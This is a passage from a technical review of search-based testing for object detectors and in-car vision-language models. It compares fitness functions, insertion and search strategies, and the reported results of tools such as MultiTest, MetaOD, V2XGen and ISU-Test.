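A fixed list of questions avoids the problem of changing object counts. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues, 2026) tests models that answer questions about a camera image of a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. Its tool, ISU-Test, renders the scenes, so it has the right answers.

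The score is the total weight of the correct answers. Eight of the twelve features, including the seat belt, the child and the luggage, have a weight of 0.10. The other four, which are the driver's gender and emotion, a cola bottle and a cola can, have a weight of 0.05, so the weights add up to 1. A model that misclassifies the driver's emotion and misses the child seat scores 0.85. The published formula also divides by the number of features, but this is probably a mistake, because a perfect answer would then score far below the pass mark of 1.

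Sorokin and colleagues ran both the search and random generation on several models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, the table shows the share of scenes that counted as failures at different thresholds.

| Failure threshold | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (any wrong answer) | 60.0% | 38.2% |
| 0.9 | 29.7% | 4.2% |
| 0.8 | 15.2% | 1.5% |

The share of scenes with any mistake was 1.6 times as high in the guided search as in the random runs, and the share at the threshold of 0.8 was about ten times as high. A graded score should have this effect, because the search can continue from one wrong answer to two. The benefit is even clearer with MoonDream2, a small open model. It made at least one mistake in every scene, guided or random, so a pass-or-fail score would have been the same for all of them. With the graded score and a threshold of 0.5, 64.0% of guided scenes and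 52.5% of random ones counted as failures, although the random runs varied widely.

In another experiment, the models described each scene in free text, and ISU-Test scored how similar each description was to a reference caption. At thresholds of 0.9 and above, every scene failed with both methods, because the similarity measures, although they can vary smoothly, also penalise correct descriptions that are worded differently from the caption.

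### Confidence as a guide

Confidence is the obvious choice for a graded score in black-box testing because detectors already report it, but it may not fall before a detector fails.

*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested detectors on simulated groceries that a robot has to find among other objects. As clutter increased, the share of scenes in which the target was visible fell from 52% to 16%, but the average confidence of Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for objects named in a text prompt, rose from 0.48 to 0.51. Its confidence depended more on the product than on the clutter. It averaged 0.60 for cream cheese, which was visible in none of its scenes, and 0.39 for ketchup, which was visible in 88%. A search that minimized this confidence would therefore favor inserting ketchup over finding difficult positions.

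Detecting groceries with a text-prompted detector differs from detecting cars with LiDAR, but a similar effect is possible in MultiTest because it draws its cars from a library of 1,674 models. A tester could reduce the effect by comparing confidence only between placements of the same model.

Detections can also disappear with little prior drop in confidence. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) moved, resized or rotated an object in COCO photographs, or replaced the background. With new natural backgrounds, the number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227% across five detectors, while the number of false detections fell. For most of the missed objects, the detectors seemed to have formed no usable box, rather than one whose confidence had dropped below the cut-off.

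If this also happens with inserted cars, a graded score would be nearly as flat as F_miss. But a new background is a much larger change than moving a car by half a metre, so confidence could still fall gradually between neighbouring positions. Measuring the detector's confidence along a line of closely spaced placements would be a quick way to check.

Another problem is that detector scores vary systematically with distance (*Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection*, 2026). Suppose a detector's confidence is 0.9 for an ordinary car at 20 metres and 0.6 for the same car at 60 metres. The graded alternative to F_miss, before its weight of 0.5, gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the near car and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the far one. The search could double the score just by moving the car away, even though the formula is meant to favour near objects.

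The paper proves that if the chance of a detection being correct depends on both confidence and distance, the best cut-off depends on distance too. For each distance d, it is the lowest confidence s at which

P_true(s, d) / P_false(s, d) ≥ C_false / C_miss

P_true and P_false are the probabilities that the detection is right or wrong, and C_false and C_miss are the penalties for accepting a false detection and rejecting a true one. If the penalty for rejecting a true detection is four times the penalty for accepting a false one, the detector should keep any box with at least a 20% chance of being right. That might mean a confidence threshold of 0.3 at 10 metres and 0.15 at 60 metres.

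A tester can estimate these chances from labelled recordings by measuring the share of detections at each confidence and distance that match a real object. The fitness function could then use that share instead of the raw confidence. This would remove much of the effect of distance, but would require enough labelled examples at each distance.

### Uncertainty and consistency

Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, compared several guides directly. They tested a network that labels each pixel of a Mars image as soil, sand, rock or bedrock. The search chose a rover's position and heading in a simulator, and a generative network made the resulting image look realistic. The guides were:

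- **Mirroring:** flip the image, run the network again and compare the two results.
- **Noise:** do the same after adding slight random noise.
- **Surprise adequacy:** compare the activity inside the network with its activity on the training images.
- **Monte Carlo dropout:** run the network five times with random parts switched off, and measure how much the results vary.

They also ran random generation and a search that used the correct labels. The table shows the network's accuracy on the images each method produced, measured as the average IoU between predicted and true regions. A lower value means the method found harder images.

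| Guide | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mirroring | 0.46 |
| Correct labels | 0.50 |
| Noise | 0.50 |
| Surprise adequacy | 0.51 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.60 |
| None (random) | 0.62 |

Scoring scenes by uncertainty barely improved on random generation. Attaoui and Pastore suggest that mirroring worked better because it detects an actual error. If the network's results for an image and its mirror image disagree, at least one of them is wrong, whereas a network can be uncertain and still give the right answer.

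The published formulas leave some doubt about the result for dropout. The search looks for low scores, and the score for dropout is the variation itself, so a low score would mean the network is certain. If the program followed the formula, it searched in the wrong direction. The formula for surprise adequacy has the same problem, but surprise adequacy still guided the search well, so the program may reverse the sign in both cases.

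Mirroring would be easy to try with inserted cars, since the tester can flip the camera image and the point cloud together. The tester can already use the inserted car's label to check whether the detector found it, so mirroring would mainly help to rank scenes in which the detector made no mistake. If the detector finds a car with an IoU of 0.9 in one version and 0.6 in the other, it may be close to missing the car. Mirroring doubles the number of detector runs, and the detector needs to have been trained on mirrored scenes. Attaoui and Pastore had to retrain their network on flipped images. A detector trained only where people drive on the right might do worse on a mirrored street for reasons unrelated to the inserted car.

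### Neuron coverage

Earlier work on testing neural networks often used a score that doesn't depend on the network's output. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. If one test activates four of a network's ten neurons and a second test activates two others, the coverage is 60%.

The idea of neuron coverage comes from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, which runs nearly the same code for every input, but neuron coverage does vary. The 10,000 test images in the MNIST handwritten digit collection covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

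Researchers then refined the measure. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several variants. One divides the range of values each neuron took during training into sections and counts the sections the tests reach. Another counts the neurons whose values fall outside this range during the tests.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) raised early doubts about neuron coverage. Attaoui and Pastore also cite several studies that found neuron activations of little use for finding failures. For example, a car in an unusual colour could activate new neurons and raise coverage even though the detector finds it easily. Coverage also can't be measured in black-box testing.

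### Diversity and separate objectives

A search that selects only for high scores may return the same failure many times, such as a car missed at almost the same spot behind the same van. The fitness functions in MultiTest and V2XGen have no term for diversity. MultiTest gets some variety by starting from many seed scenes, but V2XGen's single ranking could fill up with versions of a few crowded streets.

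Sorokin and colleagues measure the difference between two scenes by counting the categories that differ, such as the colour of the luggage, and adding the scaled differences in numerical features. For inserted cars, a similar measure could combine position, heading and car model. In the study's free-text experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the search reached 86% of the groups of similar failures, compared with 24% for random generation. With questions and answers, both methods reached every group, so the diversity term made no visible difference there.

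Attaoui and Pastore give each new image a penalty for being similar to those already in the collection:

penalty = 1 / (1 + distance to the nearest image)

The distance between images is measured using features that another network computes from them. The median distance to the nearest image was about 13 for all the guided methods and 5.9 for random generation. The guided methods add a new image only if it is more than 12 away from all the others; otherwise it can only replace its nearest neighbour. This rule therefore produces most of the difference, and a fairer baseline would apply it to the random images too.

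Yousefizadeh and colleagues instead use fitness clearing. Within each group of similar tests, only the best few keep their scores, and the search mostly ignores the rest. This leaves the fitness formula unchanged, so the tester does not have to decide how to weigh diversity against severity.

A search can also keep all its objectives separate instead of adding them up. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) describes the usual approach, which keeps every non-dominated test. A test is non-dominated if no other test is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose three scenes have these scores:

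| Scene | F_miss | F_loc | MultiTest's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.425 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0625 |

The weighted sum ranks A above B, so a search that keeps only the best scene loses B's severe localisation error. With separate objectives, the search keeps A and B and drops C, which is worse than both on each term. The tester can then decide which failures matter after the search, instead of choosing weights before it.

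Ranking scenes this way works less well with many objectives, because most scenes then beat each of the others on at least one objective. If the scores are independent and ties are impossible, the chance that one of two random scenes beats the other on every objective is 2 × 0.5ᵐ for m objectives. That is 50% with two objectives, 25% with three and about 3% with six. A search with four objectives (missed objects, false detections, localisation and diversity) could rank only one random pair in eight.

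## Searching for the placements that score highest

A fitness function only ranks existing scenes, so a tool also needs a way to generate new ones. MetaOD uses a fixed rule to decide where to paste an object, V2XGen generates scenes at random and keeps the best, and MultiTest adds each new car to the best scene so far.

### Pasting next to an existing object

Wang and Su call MetaOD's rule "guided insertion", although it doesn't use a score. The program picks an existing object in the photograph at random, then samples a position for the new object from a region centred on the existing one.

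They tried the rule in a pilot study with eight detectors, pasting a picture of a bird into 50 COCO photographs. For each object in a photograph they made ten images with the bird close to an existing object, and ten with the bird at a random position. This gave 14,850 images, apparently for each method. (The counts for some detectors, such as 1,190, are odd multiples of ten, so they can't be the sum of two equal sets.)

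Placing the bird near another object led to 2,529 errors, about 17 per hundred images, compared with 1,454, about 10 per hundred, for random placement. All eight detectors made more errors with near-object placement. The proportional increase was smallest for Google's commercial service, from 365 to 461, and largest for SSD Mobilenet, from 45 to 112.

Wang and Su think that a nearby object disturbs the parts of the image a detector uses to recognise its neighbours. This fits Rosenfeld and colleagues' finding that detectors also use pixels outside an object. But the pasted bird's hard edges are also close to the neighbour, and they may cause some of the extra errors.

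The rates may not carry over to other objects and photographs. In the main experiment, with 500 photographs and objects chosen to match the scene, near-object placement caused failures in 28,959 of 282,820 images, or 10.2%. That is about the rate for random placement in the pilot, although the pilot counted errors rather than images.

### Moving the object while the failure persists

Inserting objects near existing ones leaves much of the photograph untested, so when MetaOD finds a failure, it moves the inserted object towards the centroid, the average position of the objects in the photograph. The idea comes from delta debugging, which shortens a failing program input piece by piece while checking that it still fails.

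MetaOD first tries the centroid. If the detector makes no error there, MetaOD moves back halfway and tries again. It then moves toward the centroid after each detector error and away from it after each correct result or overlap, stopping when the positions get too close together.

Suppose the centroid is 400 pixels away and the detector fails until the object has moved 30% of the way there. The program tries 100%, 50%, 25%, 37.5% and 31.25%, and the detector fails only at 25%. After these five detector runs, the program has narrowed the point where the failures end to between 25% and 31.25% of the distance, a range of 25 pixels.

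Halving works well if there is only one failing stretch. If the detector also fails between 55% and 65% of the way, the program tries the same five positions and misses the second stretch. Rosenfeld and colleagues saw detections change after slight shifts, so separate failing stretches are plausible.

Relocation added 9,386 failing images to the original 28,959. Wang and Su give its contribution as 32.4%, which is the ratio of these two numbers, but relocated images make up 24.5% of all failing images. There were 12,824 relocated images before they removed duplicates, which arise because objects from different starting points can end up at the same centroid. Of the objects that moved, 21.9% reached the centroid while still causing a failure, and 40.2% covered at least 40% of the distance.

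Wang and Su report 292,206 test images, which is exactly ten for each of the 28,282 detected objects plus the 9,386 relocated images that failed. The total therefore seems to leave out every relocation attempt that the detector passed, and so to understate how many images were tested. Leaving them out raises the overall failure rate to 13.1%, compared with 10.2% for the original insertions.

Relocation uses the detector's output only to check whether the detector still fails. It makes the collection of failures more varied but does not search for worse ones.

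### Generating many scenes and keeping the best

Guo and colleagues' V2XGen makes three random changes to each seed scene. Each change inserts, deletes, moves, turns or resizes a car, and resizing alters each dimension by at most 10%. The program runs the cooperative detector on the scene and calculates a fitness score only after it has made all three changes.

V2XGen keeps the scenes in a fixed-length list sorted by fitness. Once the list is full, a new scene replaces the lowest-scoring one only if it scores higher. The result is the same as generating all the scenes first and then keeping the highest-scoring ones.

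This is selection rather than step-by-step search, because the score of one scene doesn't affect how the program makes the next. This lets many computers work on different scenes at once. But the method can't produce harder scenes than random generation does, only discard the easier ones.

For example, if 2% of random scenes contain a serious failure, a tester who generates 5,000 scenes and keeps the 100 that score highest may get almost all serious failures. A random 100 would contain about two. Scoring reduces the work of inspecting failures, but all of them were already among the 5,000 random scenes, and the tester still had to run the detector on every scene.

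Selection is also slow to find failures that require several objects to be suitably placed at once. If a failure requires three cars, and a random placement has a 10% chance of being suitable for each, only about one random scene in a thousand will show it. If the score shows when each placement is suitable, a program that places one car at a time needs about ten tries per car, or 30 in total.

### MultiTest's greedy loop

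MultiTest uses this step-by-step method as a greedy search, accepting each improvement as soon as it finds one and never undoing it. It makes up to five attempts for each car.

The following trace uses invented scores for a seed scene with a fitness of 0.10.

| Car | Try | Fitness | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None (collision) | Discard |
| 1 | 2 | 0.08 | Discard |
| 1 | 3 | 0.14 | Keep |
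| 2 | 1 | 0.52 | Keep |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | Discard |
| 3 | 2 | None (collision) | Discard |
| 3 | 3 | 0.52 | Discard |
| 3 | 4 | 0.41 | Discard |
| 3 | 5 | 0.47 | Discard |

The final scene has two inserted cars and a fitness of 0.52. The program made nine tries and ran the detector eight times, including once on the seed scene, because it skips the detector when a placement causes a collision. The third try for car 3 failed because its score equalled the best score but did not exceed it.

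Unlike the procedure described here, the published pseudocode ends by saving the last candidate generated instead of the last one kept. In the trace, that would be the scene with a fitness of 0.47, which contains all three cars. The saved labels would cover only the first two, so a correct detection of the third car would count as a false detection.

This is probably a slip in the notation, since Gao and colleagues write that the program discards a candidate that doesn't raise the score. Anyone who reuses their released code should check which scene it saves. The case is common. Even with ten tries per car, they could insert two cars in 67% of their seed scenes but three in only 49%.

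MultiTest makes less use of the score than it could. It picks each new pose from anywhere on the road, regardless of how earlier poses scored. If a car 22 metres away raises the fitness, the program doesn't try 21 or 23 metres to see whether the fitness rises further. It also accepts the first improvement rather than the best of the five tries, so if the first try gains 0.01, it never reaches a fourth try that might have gained 0.40. Always making all five tries would avoid this, but every seed would then need 15 tries.

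### How the cost grows with the number of cars

Gao and colleagues also counted the tries in their experiment, which used 50 seed scenes and allowed up to ten tries per car. The table shows the results for EPNet, a deep-fusion detector. The last column is calculated from their figures and includes tries on scenes that the program could not complete.

| Inserted cars | Completed scenes | Average tries per completed scene | Increase over the row above | Total tries for each completed scene |
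|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 (70%) | 1.46 | | 5.7 |
| 2 | 24 (48%) | 6.42 | × 4.4 | At least 17 |
| 3 | 14 (28%) | 16.93 | × 2.6 | At least 43 |
| 4 | 10 (20%) | 27.70 | × 1.6 | At least 68 |
| 5 | 7 (14%) | 43.57 | × 1.6 | At least 105 |
| 6 | 6 (12%) | 53.00 | × 1.2 | At least 126 |

The published averages appear to leave out the scenes that the program failed to complete. An average of 50 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.02, and 43.57 is not, but 305 tries over seven completed scenes average 43.57. Each failed scene must have used all ten tries for at least one car, so with six cars, the 44 failed scenes add at least 440 tries to the 318 in the six completed ones.

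EPNet's results don't support Gao and colleagues' statement that the number of tries grows "exponentially" with the number of cars. Exponential growth would multiply the tries by about the same factor for each extra car, but EPNet's factor falls from 4.4 to 1.2. The limit of ten tries per car also caps the total at 60 for six cars, and EPNet already averages 53.

Averaged over all five detectors, the number of tries rises from 1.4 with one car to 41 with six, slightly more slowly than the square of the number of cars. The growth is closest to exponential for the detector FConv, where each extra car from the fourth onwards multiplies the tries by about 1.5.

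The share of completed scenes is closer to exponential. From the first car to the sixth, the program can add another car to between 73% and 82% of the remaining scenes on average, with no clear trend. If crowding were the main obstacle, this percentage should fall as the road fills up. But the scenes where the program can add several cars probably had more free space to begin with, which could hide such a decline.

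MultiTest's main experiments avoid most of this overhead by allowing at most 15 tries per seed. In the pseudocode, the program also saves a scene as soon as it has accepted at least one car.

### Failures that need two cars

A greedy search can miss a failure that occurs only when two inserted cars are both present. Suppose the detector misses a car 30 metres away only when more than 70% of it is hidden. Inserted car A would hide the left 40% and inserted car B the right 40%, so the detector would miss the car only if both were inserted. The LiDAR range is 100 metres, and the seed scene has a fitness of 0.10 because of a badly placed box elsewhere.

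| Inserted cars | Share of the distant car hidden | Detector's confidence in it | MultiTest's fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| A | 40% | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| B | 40% | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| A and B | 80% | No box | 0.45 |

MultiTest tries A, sees no increase and discards it. It does the same with B, so it never generates the scene with both.

If the program accepted ties, it would keep A, but it would also keep any other car that leaves the score unchanged, so it still could not distinguish A as halfway to a failure. If 5% of positions are suitable for A and another 5% for B, a random pair has a 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5% chance of being right, so the program would need to try about 200 pairs on average.

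A graded score would solve the problem without a new search method. If the fitness rose when the detector's confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.6, MultiTest would keep A and then have a good chance of finding B. More elaborate searches need many more detector runs, and they help mainly when no such score is available or when an early choice that looked good blocks a better one later.

### Genetic algorithms

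A genetic algorithm works with a population of scenes instead of a single one. In each round it generates new scenes from the current ones, scores them and keeps a fixed number for the next round. Mutation changes one feature of a scene, and crossover combines features of two scenes.

The in-car testing tool ISU-Test uses such an algorithm. Sorokin and colleagues start it with random scenes. A mutation might unfasten the seat belt or dim the light, while crossover might take the luggage from one scene and the driver from another. Some combinations are impossible, such as a suitcase and a child in the same place, so the program applies rules after each step. If it generates a scene it has already tested, it draws a new one at random.

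For street scenes, each member of the population could be a list of inserted cars and their poses. Crossover could then combine car A from one scene with car B from another, which the greedy search fails to do. Both scenes would have to come from the same seed, since a position on one road may be inside a building on another, and the program would have to check the combined cars for collisions.

The algorithm still has to keep A and B long enough to combine them. If neither raises the score, it keeps them only by chance or because it also rewards variety, as ISU-Test does. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* argues more generally that search-based methods depend strongly on how they represent tests and on their fitness functions.

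ISU-Test found at least one mistake in 66.5% and 61.7% of the scenes it generated for two BMW prototypes, compared with 37.2% and 30.0% for random generation. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of crossover from that of mutation and selection. Each run tested about 490 to 610 scenes. If a genetic algorithm needed 600 scenes for every street seed, it would need 40 times MultiTest's limit of 15.

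### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is designed to need few tests. The guided search that Dreossi and colleagues proposed uses this method. After each detector run, it updates a statistical model of the scores and uses the model to choose the next position to try.

To find pairs of cars, the program has to search for both poses at once. Placing one car on a known road surface requires three numbers (two coordinates and a heading), so two cars require six and three require nine. The number of combinations grows quickly. A grid of 2-metre squares on a road 40 metres long and 8 metres wide has 80 positions, which allow 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples, before counting headings and car models.

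The search can use the model to skip most of these combinations only if similar placements get similar scores. In the example with A and B, the score is 0.10 almost everywhere. Until the program happens to try a suitable pair, the model predicts 0.10 everywhere, and the search can only spread its tests evenly. Sudden changes after a small shift, like those Rosenfeld and colleagues saw, also make the predictions less useful.

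Updating the model also takes time, which grows with the cube of the number of tests in the standard calculation, so an update with ten times as many tests takes 1,000 times as long. For a few hundred tests, this is usually quick compared with rendering the scenes and running the detector. Bayesian optimisation is therefore most useful for placing one car when each test is slow.

### Tree search

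Tree search treats a scene as a series of decisions. The seed scene is the root of the tree, each branch adds a car in a particular pose, and further branches add the next car. Monte Carlo tree search repeats four steps:

1. Follow the branches from the root, choosing at each fork between those that have done well and those it has rarely tried.
2. Add a new branch.
3. Complete the scene with random choices and score it.
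4. Add the result to the record of every branch on the path.

A common rule for the first step is to choose the branch with the highest value of

Q + c · √(ln N / n)

where Q is the branch's average result, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the fork, and c sets how strongly the search prefers branches it has rarely tried. Take c = 0.5 and a fork with 12 visits. A branch with an average of 0.3 after ten tries gets 0.55, and a branch with an average of 0.2 after two tries gets 0.76, so the search tries the second one again.

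The fourth step helps with pairs. Car A doesn't raise the score by itself, but if the program later adds B at random and the detector fails, the branch with A gets some of the credit, and the search returns to it more often. However, if B causes a failure at 5% of positions, finding one takes about 20 tries from A's branch on average, and the search has to make a similar number of tries from many branches that don't produce a failure.

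In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) applied tree search to simulated rain instead of inserted objects. They tested a LiDAR system that detects vehicles, tracks them over time and predicts their paths. At each moment in a recorded drive, the search chose how the rain would disturb the point cloud. The possible disturbances are countless, like the possible poses of an inserted car, so the search limited the number of branches at each fork and added more only as it visited that fork more often.

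The system failed if it lost track of a vehicle, misjudged its position by more than 2 metres, or made predictions that all ended more than 15 metres off. Failures that also occurred without the added rain did not count. The researchers ran both tree search and random search on 123 scenes from nuScenes, with up to 2,000 iterations per scene for each method. The right-hand columns are calculated from their average times per scene, which were 90 minutes for tree search and 60 for random search.

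| Rain and type of failure | Scenes with a failure, tree search | Scenes with a failure, random | Failures per 100 hours, tree search | Failures per 100 hours, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 mm per hour, any failure | 51.2% | 25.1% | 34 | 25 |
| 5 to 15 mm per hour, any failure | 31.7% | 22.1% | 21 | 22 |
| 5 to 15 mm per hour, wrong predictions only | 29.3% | 21.9% | 20 | 22 |

Tree search found failures in more scenes in every setting. Per hour of computing it was clearly better only in heavy rain, assuming that the average times apply to all three settings. A tester with few scenes should therefore prefer tree search, while one with a large supply could find about as many light-rain failures by running random search on more of them. (Tree search was also looking for likely failures, which this count ignores.)

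A smaller experiment by Delecki and colleagues shows how searching over a whole sequence can help. Their search could remove LiDAR points from one turning vehicle, and at first it removed some at every moment. After more iterations, it found that removing 15 points at the third moment was enough to make the detector get the vehicle's heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, and the system predicted that the vehicle would drive the opposite way. An attack that treated each moment separately removed 112 points.

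Running the same 2,000 iterations with inserted objects could take hours per seed scene. In MetaOD's 2019 tests, generating an image and running the slowest detector on it took about 14 seconds, so 2,000 images would take nearly eight hours. Amazon's service took about 1.1 seconds per image, or 37 minutes for 2,000. Faster hardware would shorten these times, but tree search would still need more than 100 times as many tries per seed as MultiTest allows.

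Deep reinforcement learning may need fewer trials. It trains a neural network to choose the next step from the results of earlier ones, so what it learns in one situation can carry over to similar ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared it with tree search on a simulated vehicle approaching a crosswalk. Deep reinforcement learning found collisions that were more likely to occur, and it used fewer simulator runs, but the study tested driving decisions, not detection.

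Wang and Su suggest reinforcement learning as a next step for MetaOD. A network choosing any position in a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels would have 307,200 options, which they consider too many for easy training. They propose letting the network move the object up, down, left or right from its last position instead. The network would get a reward when the detector makes an error, so it would have nothing to learn from until the first error.

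## How many more failures guided search finds

In 2019, Wang and Su ran eight detectors on 292,206 MetaOD images made from 500 photographs, and 38,345 of the images caused a failure. The failure rate ranged from 10.5% for a pretrained TensorFlow model to 15.6% for Amazon's commercial service. The experiment took 613 hours and cost $538 in cloud fees, or about 1.4 cents per failing image.

These totals show that failures were easy to find, but not how much the placement rule helped, because only the pilot study included random placement. The failures also come from only 500 photographs. Paired with eight detectors, these make 4,000 combinations, each with nearly ten failing images on average. Many of the failures within a combination may involve the same fragile detection, which disappears wherever the tester pastes the new object.

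### MultiTest against random insertion

Gao and colleagues compared guided and random generation using 200 seed scenes from KITTI. They tested five detectors published between 2018 and 2020. Three combine camera and LiDAR data, one uses only images and one uses only point clouds. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

The table gives averages over the four detectors that return 3D boxes and the four that return 2D boxes. The drop in AP is relative to the detector's score on the original data, and the other rows count errors.

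| Measure | 3D, guided | 3D, random | 2D, guided | 2D, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in AP (points) | 22.80 | 8.95 | 18.47 | 11.49 |
| Missed objects | 108 | 72 | 80 | 56 |
| Localisation errors | 36 | 35 | 45 | 34 |
| False detections | 50 | 45 | 2 | 1 |

Every detector did worse on the guided scenes than on the random ones. In 3D, the most robust detector lost 0.5 points on random scenes and 10.3 on guided ones.

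Most of the additional errors are missed objects, which rose by about 50% in 3D and 43% in 2D. Localisation errors in 3D hardly changed. This fits MultiTest's fitness function, in which missed objects have the most influence.

Even with random insertion, MultiTest lowered the detectors' AP more than the older tools MetaOD and TauLiM combined, which lowered it by 3.10 points in 3D and 0.96 in 2D. Without guidance, MultiTest keeps about 30% of the guided version's lead over that combination in 3D and about 60% in 2D. This part of the lead comes from MultiTest's rendering and placement, and from inserting up to three cars instead of one.

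MetaOD on its own lowered AP by less than 1 point in this comparison, although 13% of the images in Wang and Su's experiment caused failures. The two experiments used different detectors, photographs and measures. One lost detection can make an image fail MetaOD's check, but it barely affects the AP of a dataset with several hundred cars.

The guided set may also leave out the easiest scenes, because the published MultiTest algorithm saves nothing for a seed if no placement raises the score. Suppose the detector handles every placement correctly in 50 of the 200 seed scenes, so guided generation drops those 50 while random generation keeps them. If the random scenes contain 72 missed objects, the average is 0.36 misses per scene over all 200 scenes, but 0.48 over the other 150. Dropping the easy seeds would therefore raise the failure rate by a third even if guided search found no better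 placements.

The same effect would make the guided error counts look too low, since they would come from fewer scenes. This could partly explain why the drop in AP grew 2.5 times in 3D while the number of missed objects grew only 1.5 times. But MultiTest's *replication package*, the published code with its instructions, describes the setting of 200 both as the number of seeds and as the number of scenes to generate. If the program keeps drawing seeds until it has 200 finished scenes, the counts are comparable, but the guided set still contains only seeds where the search succeeded.

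### What each method spent

Guided generation runs the detector once on each seed scene and once for each of up to 15 tries, for a maximum of 16 runs per seed, or 3,200 for 200 seeds.

Gao and colleagues do not state how often random generation ran the detector. The instructions for MultiTest describe the random option as producing synthetic data only, so it probably doesn't run the detector until the final evaluation. Both methods started from the same number of seeds, but guided search could use thousands of detector runs to choose its scenes, while random generation probably had none.

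A fairer baseline would generate 15 random scenes per seed, run the detector on each and keep the one with the highest fitness. Suppose a random scene has a 20% chance of making the detector miss a car. The chance that at least one of 15 does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96%, though it would be lower in practice because scenes from the same seed tend to produce the same result. The published comparison gives guided generation 15 attempts per seed but random generation only one, so in this example it would credit random generation with only 20%.

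MultiTest might still beat this stronger baseline, since it builds each scene on a partial success. Gao and colleagues' results don't show whether it would, because they don't separate the benefit of building step by step from the benefit of trying more often.

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) reports that the response times of cloud-based models varied substantially with the time of day, which changes how many tests fit into a budget measured in hours. Commercial detection services, like those in Wang and Su's experiment, could vary in the same way, so it is safer to limit the number of detector runs than the time.

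*DreamTest* (2026), a paper on testing agents trained by reinforcement learning, compares methods in a way that would also suit object insertion. It gives every method the same number of simulator runs to confirm its predicted failures. It combines each source of guidance with the same three search algorithms, which shows whether an advantage comes from the guidance or from the search. It excludes exact replays of known failures and groups the rest to count how many different behaviours each method found.

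### V2XGen's selection

Guo and colleagues evaluated V2XGen on two datasets, V2V4Real and V2X-Real, with six cooperative detection systems. They used half of each test set as seeds, made one, two or three changes to each scene, and combined the results into one pool. The guided version kept the 15% of scenes with the highest fitness, while the random version kept a random 15%. The researchers repeated the experiment three times.

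For the early-fusion system on V2V4Real, the random scenes contained 653 occlusion errors and the guided scenes 1,887. Long-range errors rose from 399 to 672, and AP fell from 59.6 to 54.1. The next table averages the results over all six systems. The error rate is presumably the share of partly hidden or distant objects that the system missed.

| Dataset and error | Guided errors | Random errors | Ratio | Guided rate | Random rate | Ratio |
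|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2V4Real, occlusion | 1,790 | 517 | 3.5 | 36.7% | 21.8% | 1.7 |
| V2V4Real, long range | 927 | 409 | 2.3 | 30.5% | 19.7% | 1.6 |
| V2X-Real, occlusion | 738 | 390 | 1.9 | 62.5% | 45.5% | 1.4 |
| V2X-Real, long range | 1,252 | 980 | 1.3 | 86.0% | 81.2% | 1.1 |

The rates rose much less than the counts, because V2XGen's score favours crowded scenes, which contain more objects that are hard to see. For early fusion on V2V4Real, 1,887 errors at a rate of 37% imply about 5,100 partly hidden objects, while 653 errors at 27% imply about 2,400. The system also did worse per object, but more than half of the increase in errors comes from there being more objects to miss.

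A score designed to find one kind of failure does not always help find another. Guo and colleagues also tried the selection rule from CooTest, their earlier tool for testing cooperative systems in bad weather and with poor communication. It found an average of 519 occlusion errors on V2V4Real, no better than chance. On V2X-Real, it found 867 long-range errors, fewer than the 980 found by random selection.

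The guidance saves no detector runs, because under the instructions in V2XGen's *replication package*, the tester runs each system on the whole pool before selecting any scenes. A tester who selects scenes at random can skip those runs.

The guided selection also probably leaves out more than half of the pool's occlusion errors. If a random 15% contains 653 of these errors, the whole pool should contain about 653 / 0.15 = 4,350. The guided 15% contains 1,887, or 43% of that total. A tester who has already run the system on every scene could keep all of the roughly 4,350 errors.

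Guided search saves work in later steps. A person who inspects the 15% of scenes it selects sees 43% of the errors instead of 15%, and retraining on those scenes or replaying them in a slow simulator benefits in the same way. The benefit nearly disappears for long-range errors on V2X-Real, where the guided 15% contains only about 19% of the errors.

### Selecting on the errors that are later counted

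Because V2XGen's score counts the same errors as the evaluation, the comparison will favour the guided version even if the failures have no pattern.

If 1,000 missed objects were scattered at random across 1,000 scenes, about 368 scenes would have none, 368 would have one, 184 would have two and 80 would have three or more. The 150 scenes with the most missed objects would contain about 404 of them, while 150 random scenes would contain about 150. Selecting the scenes with the most missed objects would therefore be enough to produce a ratio of 2.7, close to the 2.9 that V2XGen achieved for early fusion.

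The selected failures are still real, because a deterministic detector will miss the same objects when the tester runs the scene again. But the ratio is not evidence that the score can predict failures in scenes the detector has not processed, because V2XGen never has to make that prediction.

MultiTest has the same overlap between score and evaluation, but its search does more than sort finished scenes. The search is based on the assumption that a scene where the detector already does badly is a good place to add another car. To test this, a researcher could add one random car to each high-scoring and each low-scoring scene, then compare how many new errors appear in the two groups.

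Another test would be to select scenes with one detector and run a different detector on them. If the second detector also misses more objects than it does in random scenes, the search has found situations that are difficult in general. If it doesn't, the failures are specific to the first detector. They may still be worth fixing, but the tester would have to repeat the search for every new version of the detector.

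### How many faults lie behind the failures

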